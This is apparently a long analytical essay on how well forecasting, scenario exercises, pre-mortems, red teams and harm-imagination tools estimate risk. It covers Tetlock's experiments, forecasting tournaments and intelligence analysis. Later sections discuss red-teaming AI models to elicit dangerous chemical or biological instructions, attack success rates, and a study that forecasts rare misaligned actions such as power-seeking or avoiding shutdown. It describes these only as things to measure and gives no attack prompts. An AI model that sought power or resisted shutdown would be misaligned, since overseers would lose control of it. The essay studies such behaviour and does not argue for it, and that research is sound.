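The same experiment contains some of the best evidence that listing a few reasons for failure can correct a forecast. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend studying. On a measure that averaged the two answers in days, the comparison group predicted 4.4. Classmates asked just before the exam reported an actual figure of 0.3. Students who had listed three reasons for failure predicted 1.1, much closer to the actual figure. Those who had listed twelve predicted 4.5, about the same as the comparison group.

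Klein's instruction to write whatever comes to mind in three minutes sets no quota, and probably keeps most people to reasons that come easily. A leader who demanded a dozen from everyone could leave the team reassured, because people would struggle to find that many. Groups may behave differently from these students, however, because members hear colleagues read out their lists. A group could collect thirty causes without any sense of strain, and then nothing would offset the inflation in probability judgments that support theory describes.

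### When listing helps and when it inflates

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and two colleagues (2015) tested a different kind of list, one of things people do not know. They define an unknown as a missing fact that would change a person's confidence if they learned it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The hospital team might write "we have not tested whether the oldest records will transfer", which identifies a gap in its knowledge without describing a scenario in which the transfer fails.

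In the first study by Walters and colleagues, 134 students answered trivia questions and gave reasons for their confidence. Students who cited missing information more were less overconfident, but this may be because people who feel unsure mention more gaps. The researchers then ran two experiments in which some people had to list unknowns before stating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than listing evidence for an alternative answer, a method they adapted from Koriat. Listing unknowns lowered confidence on subjects where people had been overconfident, but not where they had been well calibrated or underconfident, so it did not simply make people less confident about everything.

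Listing seems most likely to improve an estimate when it makes people use knowledge they had been neglecting, as it did for the students who predicted their study time. People need only a few reasons that come to mind easily, and these should oppose what they already believe. Listing is more likely to inflate the estimate when people break only the failure into specific causes, or when they add up separate probabilities for each cause without lowering the probability of the catch-all category.

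The effect on accuracy also depends on the true probability. In the trivia experiments, confidence could not go below 50% on a two-answer question, and most people were overconfident. Arguments against their answer, or reminders of what they did not know, moved their confidence toward 50%, which usually made it more accurate. Moving an estimate toward 50% usually makes it less accurate when the event is rare.

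Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and a group judges it correctly, assigning a support of 1 to the event and 99 to its not happening. A workshop then replaces the general description of the event with ten vivid causes, each with a support of 1. The judged probability rises to 10/109, or about 9%, which is about nine times the correct value. A long record of dam failures would expose this kind of mistake, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

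## Forecasts scored against outcomes after scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock took part in two large studies that checked forecasts against events after people had practiced thinking in scenarios. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios in the first study became less accurate, but volunteers who took a short course on scenarios in the second became more accurate.

### Experts on Canada and Japan

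*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017; first published in 2005) describes a project that tracked experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. The experts typically divided the probability among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining ground at the next election. On average, their forecasts were barely more accurate than assigning each outcome a probability of one third.

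Some forecasters did consistently better than others. Tetlock calls them foxes, people who combine many ideas and readily see the case against their own view. He calls the others hedgehogs, because they explain most things with one big theory. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayesian updating required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

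Scenario consultants promise to make their clients' thinking more open, which ought to make hedgehogs more like foxes. Tetlock tested this in the book's seventh chapter, using questions about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. For Canada, experts first answered the simple question. The exercise then split that question into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and the experts gave each branch a probability.

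Only one branch could come true, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, as they had for the simple question. Collins reports that they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Support theory predicts this kind of excess. In Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock as writing that as the stories grow more specific, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

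LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the inflation was greater for more detailed scenarios. It was also greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and for specialists than for educated people outside their own field. Caplan notes that foxes who specialized in the topic were the worst affected. They probably knew enough to see how each branch might come about and were too open-minded to dismiss it.

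Scaling the numbers back to 100% corrects the forecast only if the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. Suppose an expert gives a break-up of Canada 10% and a united Canada 90%. After the exercise, the branches that end in a break-up total 60% and the others total 98%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 38% for a break-up and 62% for a united Canada. The numbers are consistent again, but the expert now thinks a break-up almost four times as likely as before. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score worsens from 0.02 to 0.29.

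LeCompte reports that when the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. Collins reports that the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

The inconsistency is a clear mistake, whatever later happened in Canada or Japan. The loss of accuracy is less certain, and LeCompte calls the evidence for it limited. The exercise covered only two topics, and Caplan says it raised the experts' probability estimates for events that did not happen. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. If slightly more of them had voted for it, the experts who had become most worried about a break-up might have had the best scores.

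The same result may hold on other topics, because experts in the wider project already gave too much probability to change and to rare events before doing any exercise. An exercise that makes change seem even more likely will usually make such experts' forecasts less accurate.

Tetlock did find that scenario exercises helped when experts looked back on their forecasts. People often remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. According to LeCompte, scenario exercises about past conditions partly corrected these memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

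### A randomized trial of scenario training

The second study took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues, ran the experiment as part of its entry. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. The groups combined three training conditions (none, scenario or probability) with three ways of working (alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25).

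Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the year, and people could return to it later. Scenario training taught them to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against mistakes such as predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

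The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Eighty-five questions closed in time to count. They chose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardized scores within each question to avoid rewarding those who picked easy ones. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but forecasters could see their own scores, and leaderboards showed the best in each group.

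Training improved accuracy overall (F(2, 1586) = 14.29, p < .001). Forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training by about 0.2 standard deviations (t(1056) = 3.25, p ≈ .001), and those with probability training did better than those with scenario training by about 0.14 (t(1053) = 2.23, p = .026). Both differences, calculated from the t statistics, are small, though 0.2 is respectable for 45 minutes of training.

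Mellers and colleagues also give average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of a question, using only questions open for at least a month:

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
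| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came early. Averaged over the three ways of working, it improved scores by 0.04 in the first week but by less than 0.01 later. Probability training improved scores by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 in each later period. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with no training. These averages are not standardized for the choice of questions, so small gaps may mean little. Still, the pattern makes sense if imagining other outcomes mainly stops people from settling on a hasty first answer, because by the last week the news has usually ruled out most of the alternatives.

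The evidence that scenario training beats no training is stronger than the evidence that it does worse than probability training. The project's researchers later reanalyzed the first year's data using 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions. In that sample, both kinds of training improved scores by 10% or 11%, with no significant difference between them.

The three training conditions also differed in both parts of accuracy, calibration (p = .04) and, more clearly, resolution (p < .001), so training did more than make everyone a little less confident. However, Mellers and colleagues tested the three conditions together, so these results don't show how much scenario training alone improved either part.

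The statistical tests also treat the forecasters as the sample. They give good reason to think that other volunteers would have benefited in the same way on the same 85 questions, but they are weaker evidence about different questions. The second year used 114 new questions, and trained forecasters again did better, but no group received scenario training alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

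The simplest explanation is that the later course warned people about the mistakes Tetlock's experts had made. In his book six years earlier, Tetlock had described how their probabilities added up to more than 100% and how they expected too much change. The course began with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, and later asked people to consider best and worst cases. Mellers, Stone and colleagues say in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) that it also taught people to avoid overconfidence.

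The tournament's format also helped. Forecasters answered each yes-or-no question with a probability for "yes", and the remainder was the probability of "no". They could still overestimate the chance of a coup, but they could not assign 60% to a coup and 98% to no coup.

The two studies also tested different activities. Tetlock's experts worked through detailed stories about the events they were forecasting and judged the probability of each story. The volunteers learned a general method and then forecast dozens of events over several months, and they may have written no scenarios for many of these. A workshop on AI risk, in which people spend hours on a few vivid stories about one subject, is closer to the Canada exercise than to the online course.

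Scoring and the freedom to revise may have protected the volunteers from overestimating the chance of dramatic events, since anyone who kept doing so would see poor scores and could become more cautious. But the untrained volunteers were also scored and free to revise, so this can't explain why those with scenario training did better. People also revised little, making only 1.5 forecasts per question on average in the first year. The benefits of training remained significant when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one.

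The experiment cannot show which part of the scenario course helped. Imagining more futures may have made people more accurate, or the warnings may have produced all of the improvement while the imagining made no difference or even did some harm. Taking any course might also have made people more careful. Probability training did at least as well by directing people to past frequencies, so imagining futures was not necessary for the improvement. To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups: one that only practices imagining futures, one that only gets the warnings, one that gets both, and one that gets neither.

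Later years of the tournament did not settle the matter. The project merged the two courses in the second year, although the supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, still calls that year's material probability training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events were more accurate than others. The researchers found no such advantage for the political principles, one of which was to look out for wildcards, or surprising turns of events. People choose their principles to suit the question, so these results are only weak evidence about what works.

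*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with judgments of how probable each one is. The experts on Canada did much the same, and their probabilities added up to 158%, so the combination needs safeguards. A group could record its estimate for the simple question before discussing any scenarios, make the later probabilities add up to 100%, and explain any difference between the two estimates. If nobody can point to a fact or an argument that explains the change, the first estimate is probably better.

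### Why scores cannot settle rare catastrophes

In the tournament's first year, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the share of four-month periods in which such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have produced those scores.

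The trained teams may have reasoned well. If such a clash happens in one four-month period out of five, a low forecast will score well in four of them and very badly in the other. One result isn't enough to tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one, and the problem is much worse for rarer events.

Suppose a group gives a 1% probability to each of many possible disasters, and a critic thinks the true rate is 2%. The number of resolved questions needed to tell these rates apart is approximately:

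n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

In this formula p₀ is the group's rate and p₁ is the critic's. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the group is right (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if the critic is right (the power). For 1% and 2%, the result is (0.195 + 0.118)² / 0.0001, or about 980 questions. The same calculation for other pairs shows how quickly the number grows:

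| Group's rate | Critic's rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 85 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

The tournament's first year had 85 questions, exactly enough for the first comparison if all of them had concerned events of that kind. They would have been far too few for the second. If 85 events each have a 1% chance, there is a 43% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 2% chance, there is still an 18% chance that none does. The group and its critic would therefore learn very little from a year without a disaster.

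Choosing between two forecasters by Brier score takes even more data. If one always says 1% and the other always says 2%, their average scores are equal when the events happen 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, researchers would have to distinguish 1% from 1.5% to show that the first forecaster is more accurate, which takes about 4,100 questions by the same formula.

Recruiting more forecasters does not increase the number of events to score forecasts against. Mellers and colleagues' first-year calibration curves used more than 83,000 forecasts about at most 85 events. The events also have to be independent. Ten questions about one war may all resolve the same way for the same reason, and then they provide little more evidence than one. The tournament scored 199 questions in two years. At that rate, a thousand would take about ten years, even if every question concerned a rare event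 and all were independent.

Forecasts about the distant future take even longer to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analyzed forecasts that researchers had collected in 1988 and 1997, but the analysis had to wait until 2022. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts.

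If researchers instead score an exercise on ordinary questions and assume that any improvement carries over to rare disasters, they could miss that the exercise makes forecasts of rare disasters worse. Suppose scenario training improves most forecasts but leads people to say 3% when the true chance of a disaster is 1%. That error triples the estimated risk but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0008, one-fiftieth of the improvement that scenario training produced in the first week of a typical question.

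## What red teams find and what their findings say about risk

Pre-mortems and scenario workshops depend on what people can imagine. A red team can also test the reasoning behind a plan or attack an AI system, so its findings should be better evidence about risk. Researchers who study critics of plans have mostly measured ideas and the quality of decisions, and those who test AI systems usually count successful attacks, but these measures don't give the probability that something will go wrong in use.

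### Appointed critics and sincere ones

The simplest red team is a devil's advocate, one person whom a group appoints to argue against its favored plan, whatever that person privately thinks. In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of experiments on this technique. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

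The experiments use different measures of improvement. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), groups of middle managers worked on strategic plans. Groups that used structured criticism made higher-quality decisions than groups that aimed for consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. A group can make a good decision without knowing how likely each outcome is, for instance by choosing a plan that copes with several of them.

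In *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, Schwenk and Cosier (1980) came closer to testing accuracy by measuring how well people made predictions. But people can predict well without stating probabilities, so good predictions alone don't establish good calibration.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing a part could reproduce the benefits of real disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate under three conditions. Participants knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that the advocate did not, or had no idea. They produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with the devil's advocate in any of the three conditions.

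In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes a discussion of a compensation case in which both kinds of critic made identical arguments, so their content can't explain the difference. In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues summarize, hearing a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

If that happens with red teams, a half-hearted attack could make planners more confident in a plan for no good reason. An organization can reduce the danger by recruiting people who already doubt the plan. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. But none of these experiments shows whether sincere critics help a group estimate the probability of failure more accurately.

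### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Few organizations have relied on organized self-criticism more than intelligence agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, Congress required US agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", which include devil's advocacy. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved their analysis.

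Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. This is the same kind of result as a longer list from a pre-mortem. It is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, because analysts may have chosen the techniques for topics that already had more possible outcomes.

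*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a randomized experiment that tested judgment accuracy with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method many agencies teach. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count toward the total. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore ranks below a hypothesis with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though most of the evidence supports the first.

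The experiment involved 50 UK intelligence analysts. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. Everyone estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language.

With this design, the researchers could compare the estimates with a correct answer. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the evidence should raise the probability for one tribe, the Conda, from 30% to about 46%. The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's. Other trials of the technique have not had better results.

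Simple arithmetic helped far more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for example by making them add up to 100%, and then combined the analysts' answers. Together these two steps cut the average error by 61%. Both groups had also shown the inflation that support theory predicts. In an earlier study by Mandel, students judged the chance of terrorism by Al Qaeda and the chance of terrorism by anyone else. The two estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism in general.

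Criticism can also push people's confidence in the wrong direction. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so a red team that made such analysts doubt themselves further would worsen their calibration. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites a similar warning from Chang and Tetlock that structured techniques may replace one bias with its opposite.

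### Why a successful attack gives no rate

Red teams that test AI models produce firmer findings. If a tester even once gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, the developer can no longer claim that its safeguards always work. But one success doesn't show how often the safeguards will fail in use.

Testers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to misbehave. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this as the standard metric in the field. The rate depends on how the testers worked as well as on the model.

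Suppose a certain type of attack succeeds against a model 1% of the time. If testers try each attack once, they will report a success rate of about 1%. If they try each attack up to 100 times and count it as a success when any attempt works, they will report about 63% for the same model (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell whether a higher rate reflects a more dangerous model or more persistent testers.

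Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works best are poorly supported, because they rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on poor measurements of the property being compared.

Testers also choose what to attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), an early critique, examined six exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues warn that harder attacks may go untested in such exercises. Subject experts usually had more time and explored different risks in more detail, and some had access to models without their safety guardrails.

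The number of successes in an exercise therefore depends partly on the testers' hours, skills and incentives, which public reports often leave out. Only three of the six exercises came with specific examples of harmful behavior. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of them, which lets outsiders see what people tried, but organizations generally did not disclose what their expert teams cost. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for future exercises, such as how much time and computing power the team had, whether anyone could reproduce the work, and how much risk the developer would accept.

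Even with full disclosure, readers could not work out from a red team's results how often a system fails in ordinary use. Suppose a team reports 500 successes in 10,000 attacks, or 5%. If one real request in 100,000 is an attack of the same kind and quality, such attacks cause a failure in one of every two million requests. If attackers share the best methods online and one request in 1,000 uses them, the rate is at least one in 20,000. The red team's report doesn't help a reader choose between these figures.

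Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that methods which optimize an attack can find failures too rare to ever arise in practice. The same methods can miss failures that matter because they search in the wrong place or stop too early. A red team that finds nothing gives some reassurance, but how much depends on how good its search was.

More recent work suggests that these weaknesses persist. In 2025 Majumdar and colleagues argued that AI red teaming is cut off from established practice in computer security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. Microsoft's team tries to imitate real attacks on complete products, so its findings reflect actual use better than tests of a model alone. But the team chooses which attacks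 to try, so its successes show what can go wrong and what to fix.

Red teaming remains popular. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories and other experts in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. That is sensible advice if the purpose is to find and fix faults. But Feffer and colleagues object to treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about safety, which they say comes close to "security theater".

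### Comparing teams with and without AI

A red team can provide evidence about probability if some of its members work without the AI system. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. RAND reported that using a language model made little appreciable difference to the teams' ability to plan a viable attack.

Ordinary red teaming can show that a model gives out dangerous information, but not whether the model adds to the risk, because the same information might be easy to find online. Comparing teams that have the model with teams that don't gives an estimate of how much the AI adds to what people can already do.

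Suppose ten groups attempt an attack in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI doubled each group's chance to 2%, that chance would rise to about 18%. An exercise like RAND's can help estimate how much AI raises each group's chance. It can't show how many groups will try, whether AI would lead more groups to try, or whether a plan that looks viable on paper would work in a laboratory.

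A finding of little difference also needs careful reading when there are few teams. Suppose 1 of 10 teams produces a workable plan without AI and 3 of 10 do so with it. AI may have tripled the danger, but if it had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 58% of the time. The difference would not be statistically significant, and a hurried reader might take that as evidence of safety.

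The RAND result also applies only to the models of its time. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the exercise doesn't show that today's systems add little. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have chosen a deadlier weapon or found other ways to do massive harm with a language model. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each major generation of models to keep the estimate current.

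### From a small test to millions of requests

Jones and colleagues tackled a different part of the problem, how often a model will misbehave once many people use it. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer on each request would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 requests. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The general formula is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

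Here p₁ is the chance that the first request produces the harmful answer, p₂ is the chance for the second, and so on up to the last request, n.

A pass-or-fail test reveals little about chances this small. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen requests produces a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Jones and colleagues learned more from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer would show the harmful behavior. They sometimes estimated this by sampling hundreds of answers, but usually they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model.

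Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, roughly following this rule:

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

Only one request in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. The researchers estimate c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then apply the rule to a much larger n.

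For example, suppose testers try 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ (one-in-a-million) chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ (1-in-10,000) chance. A tenfold increase in requests therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent falls to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The testers would forecast that the most dangerous of 100,000 requests has about a 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) chance of producing the harmful answer, although no request they tested came near that.

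To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

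The comparison is unusual because it scores forecasts of very unlikely events against what happened, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. Researchers can check such forecasts by sending a model another 90,000 requests. They have no similar way to test forecasts about world politics. The method also did better than a simpler one that extrapolates from the typical request instead of the worst ones. The simpler method underestimated the worst request's danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, the new method's forecasts from 1,000 requests were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, and the simpler method's by about 300.

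Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions about what it would do. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

The main limitation is that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and people find new uses for a model after its release. Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts stay accurate after such changes. Their largest extrapolations covered about a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular model may receive billions.

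The method also works only for behaviors that testers can define and recognize in advance, so it can't estimate the probability of the catch-all category, failures nobody has named. It forecasts what a model will output, not what people will do with the output. If it forecasts that a model will reveal a dangerous recipe once in a million requests, researchers still need something like the RAND comparison to find out how much the recipe would help.

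### Writing down predictions before the results arrive

Red-team results could also be used to test the people who rely on them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to check whether someone who approves an AI system understands it well enough to do so. Its example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share workspaces with people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software.

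In one of their tests, published in August 2026, the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a confidence level before each red-team result arrives, then compares the prediction with the result. This prevents people from deciding in hindsight that they had expected the result. It also produces many scored forecasts within months.

Suppose a manager is 80% confident, for each of 50 attacks, that RobotCorp's controls will stop it, and they stop 30. She was right 60% of the time, so she was overconfident by 20 points. If the attacks were independent, that gap is too large to blame on luck. With six successes in ten predictions, the gap would be the same, but a well-calibrated person would do at least that badly about one time in eight.

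The records would also show which results should change her mind. If she had given an attack a 95% chance of working and it worked, her view of the system should hardly change. If she had given it a 5% chance, she has probably misunderstood something about the controls, and the mistake may affect her other estimates too.

Barrett and colleagues chose a different standard for passing. The decision-maker must keep a list of what she does not understand, and every surprise must trace back to an item on it. This rewards people for knowing the limits of their knowledge, but a poorly calibrated person could pass by making the list broad enough. It would be harder to get a good Brier score for the same predictions with vague entries.

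Good scores would show that she can predict what this red team will find in this system, but not that she can judge the risk of serious harm. The decision depended on a probability of 1 in 10,000 in RobotCorp's safety case, and the team member assessing the decision recorded having no idea how anyone had derived it. Fifty predictions about attacks, most of which have a substantial chance of success, could not reveal whether that figure should be 1 in 1,000.

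The proposal also includes a pre-mortem, in which the decision-maker imagines that the decision has proved unsafe after six months. The project group evaluates the answer by consensus, and there is no probability to score. Barrett and colleagues designed these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

The prediction records could show whether red teaming improves estimates if companies made a small addition. A company could randomly choose half of its reviewers to read a red team's first report, then ask all the reviewers to predict the results of a second round of attacks. If those who read the report made predictions that scored better, they would have learned something from it about how likely the system is to fail under attack, not just more ways it could fail.

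## Workshops and tools for imagining harms from AI

A red team needs a system or a plan to attack, so developers who are still deciding what to build have to imagine what could go wrong. Several research groups have written software to help them, and others run games in which officials and researchers act out a future with advanced AI.

### Why developers miss harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to describe how people might misuse their work and what would happen if it failed. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of the accepted papers. Some authors considered only harms involving war, government or mass disaster. Others treated obstacles to the technology's adoption as the harm, or left ethical responsibility to engineers and users. One team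 wrote that a failure of its method would have no negative ethical or social consequences.

Boyarskaya and her co-authors call these lapses failures of imagination, a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They warn that checklists may even narrow the range of harms people consider.

Some developers also put little effort into the task. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sat in on meetings at a technology organization and found that project teams almost never discussed responsible AI. One developer said she would use the risk assessment templates only if the organization made her. One team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. A tool can therefore lengthen a list either by giving people ideas they lacked or by getting them to spend time on a job they would otherwise rush.

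### What the tools show their users

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that starts from a short account of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants. A language model lists the people the system might affect, and the user supplies the types of error to consider. The software combines the two lists into a grid and writes an unfinished story for each cell. In one cell, the system has wrongly rejected a qualified applicant, and whoever completes the story has to explain how this might harm the applicant. Online workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the stories, and the user reviews the results.

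*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) draws on events that journalists have reported. The researchers collected 42,405 articles from four technology publications, and their software kept about 2,600 that discussed undesirable consequences of social media, voice assistants or virtual reality. A language model summarized the consequence in each article. Users browse the summaries as cards, sorted by the area of life affected, and can open the original articles. The researchers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 to be accurate.

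*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that runs while someone writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and displays a warning symbol if it finds similar ones. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the reports' headlines and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The full version adds a tree, which users can edit and expand, linking each use to the people affected and the harms they might suffer.

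*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the newest of the four tools, uses data up to June 2026. It ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by their relevance to a product that the user describes, and shows the top five. A language model writes a scenario in which the user's product fails in a similar way, and suggests remedies. The tool also shows ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

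| Tool | Where the suggestions come from | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | GPT-3 and 98 online workers | 9 professionals, in interviews | Number and variety of harms; opinions of the tool |
| BLIP | Summaries of published articles | 9 researchers, then 6 others | Consequences listed; articles bookmarked |
| Farsight | Recorded incidents and a language model | 42 Google employees | Harms listed with the tool and without it |
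| RiskLens | Recorded incidents and a language model | 21 people with AI experience | People's ratings of their own assessment plans |

### Harms from the tool and harms from the person

AHA! produced the most answers, 4,113 for five planned systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not really harms. For the hiring system, online workers named an average of 11.1 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3 named 10.9, and their combined answers covered 13.6.

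Buçinca and colleagues conclude that combining workers' answers with GPT-3's gives more diverse harms than either source alone. But some of that gain comes from having more answers. Three workers completed each story and GPT-3 completed it three times, so the combined list draws on six answers instead of three. Six workers would probably also think of more harms than three. Comparing the combined list with six answers from a single source would show how much mixing the sources adds.

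These figures describe what the method produces, not what its users learn. The nine professionals who reviewed the harms said they found some they would not have thought of themselves. They also noted that AHA! may replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

Pang's first study comes closer to measuring what a tool adds for an individual. Nine computer scientists listed undesirable consequences of a technology they worked on, first from memory, then with an online search and finally with BLIP. They moved to the next method when they ran out of ideas.

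| Stage | New consequences | Minutes spent | New consequences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 7.5 | 0.81 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 | 0.47 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.5 | 0.67 |

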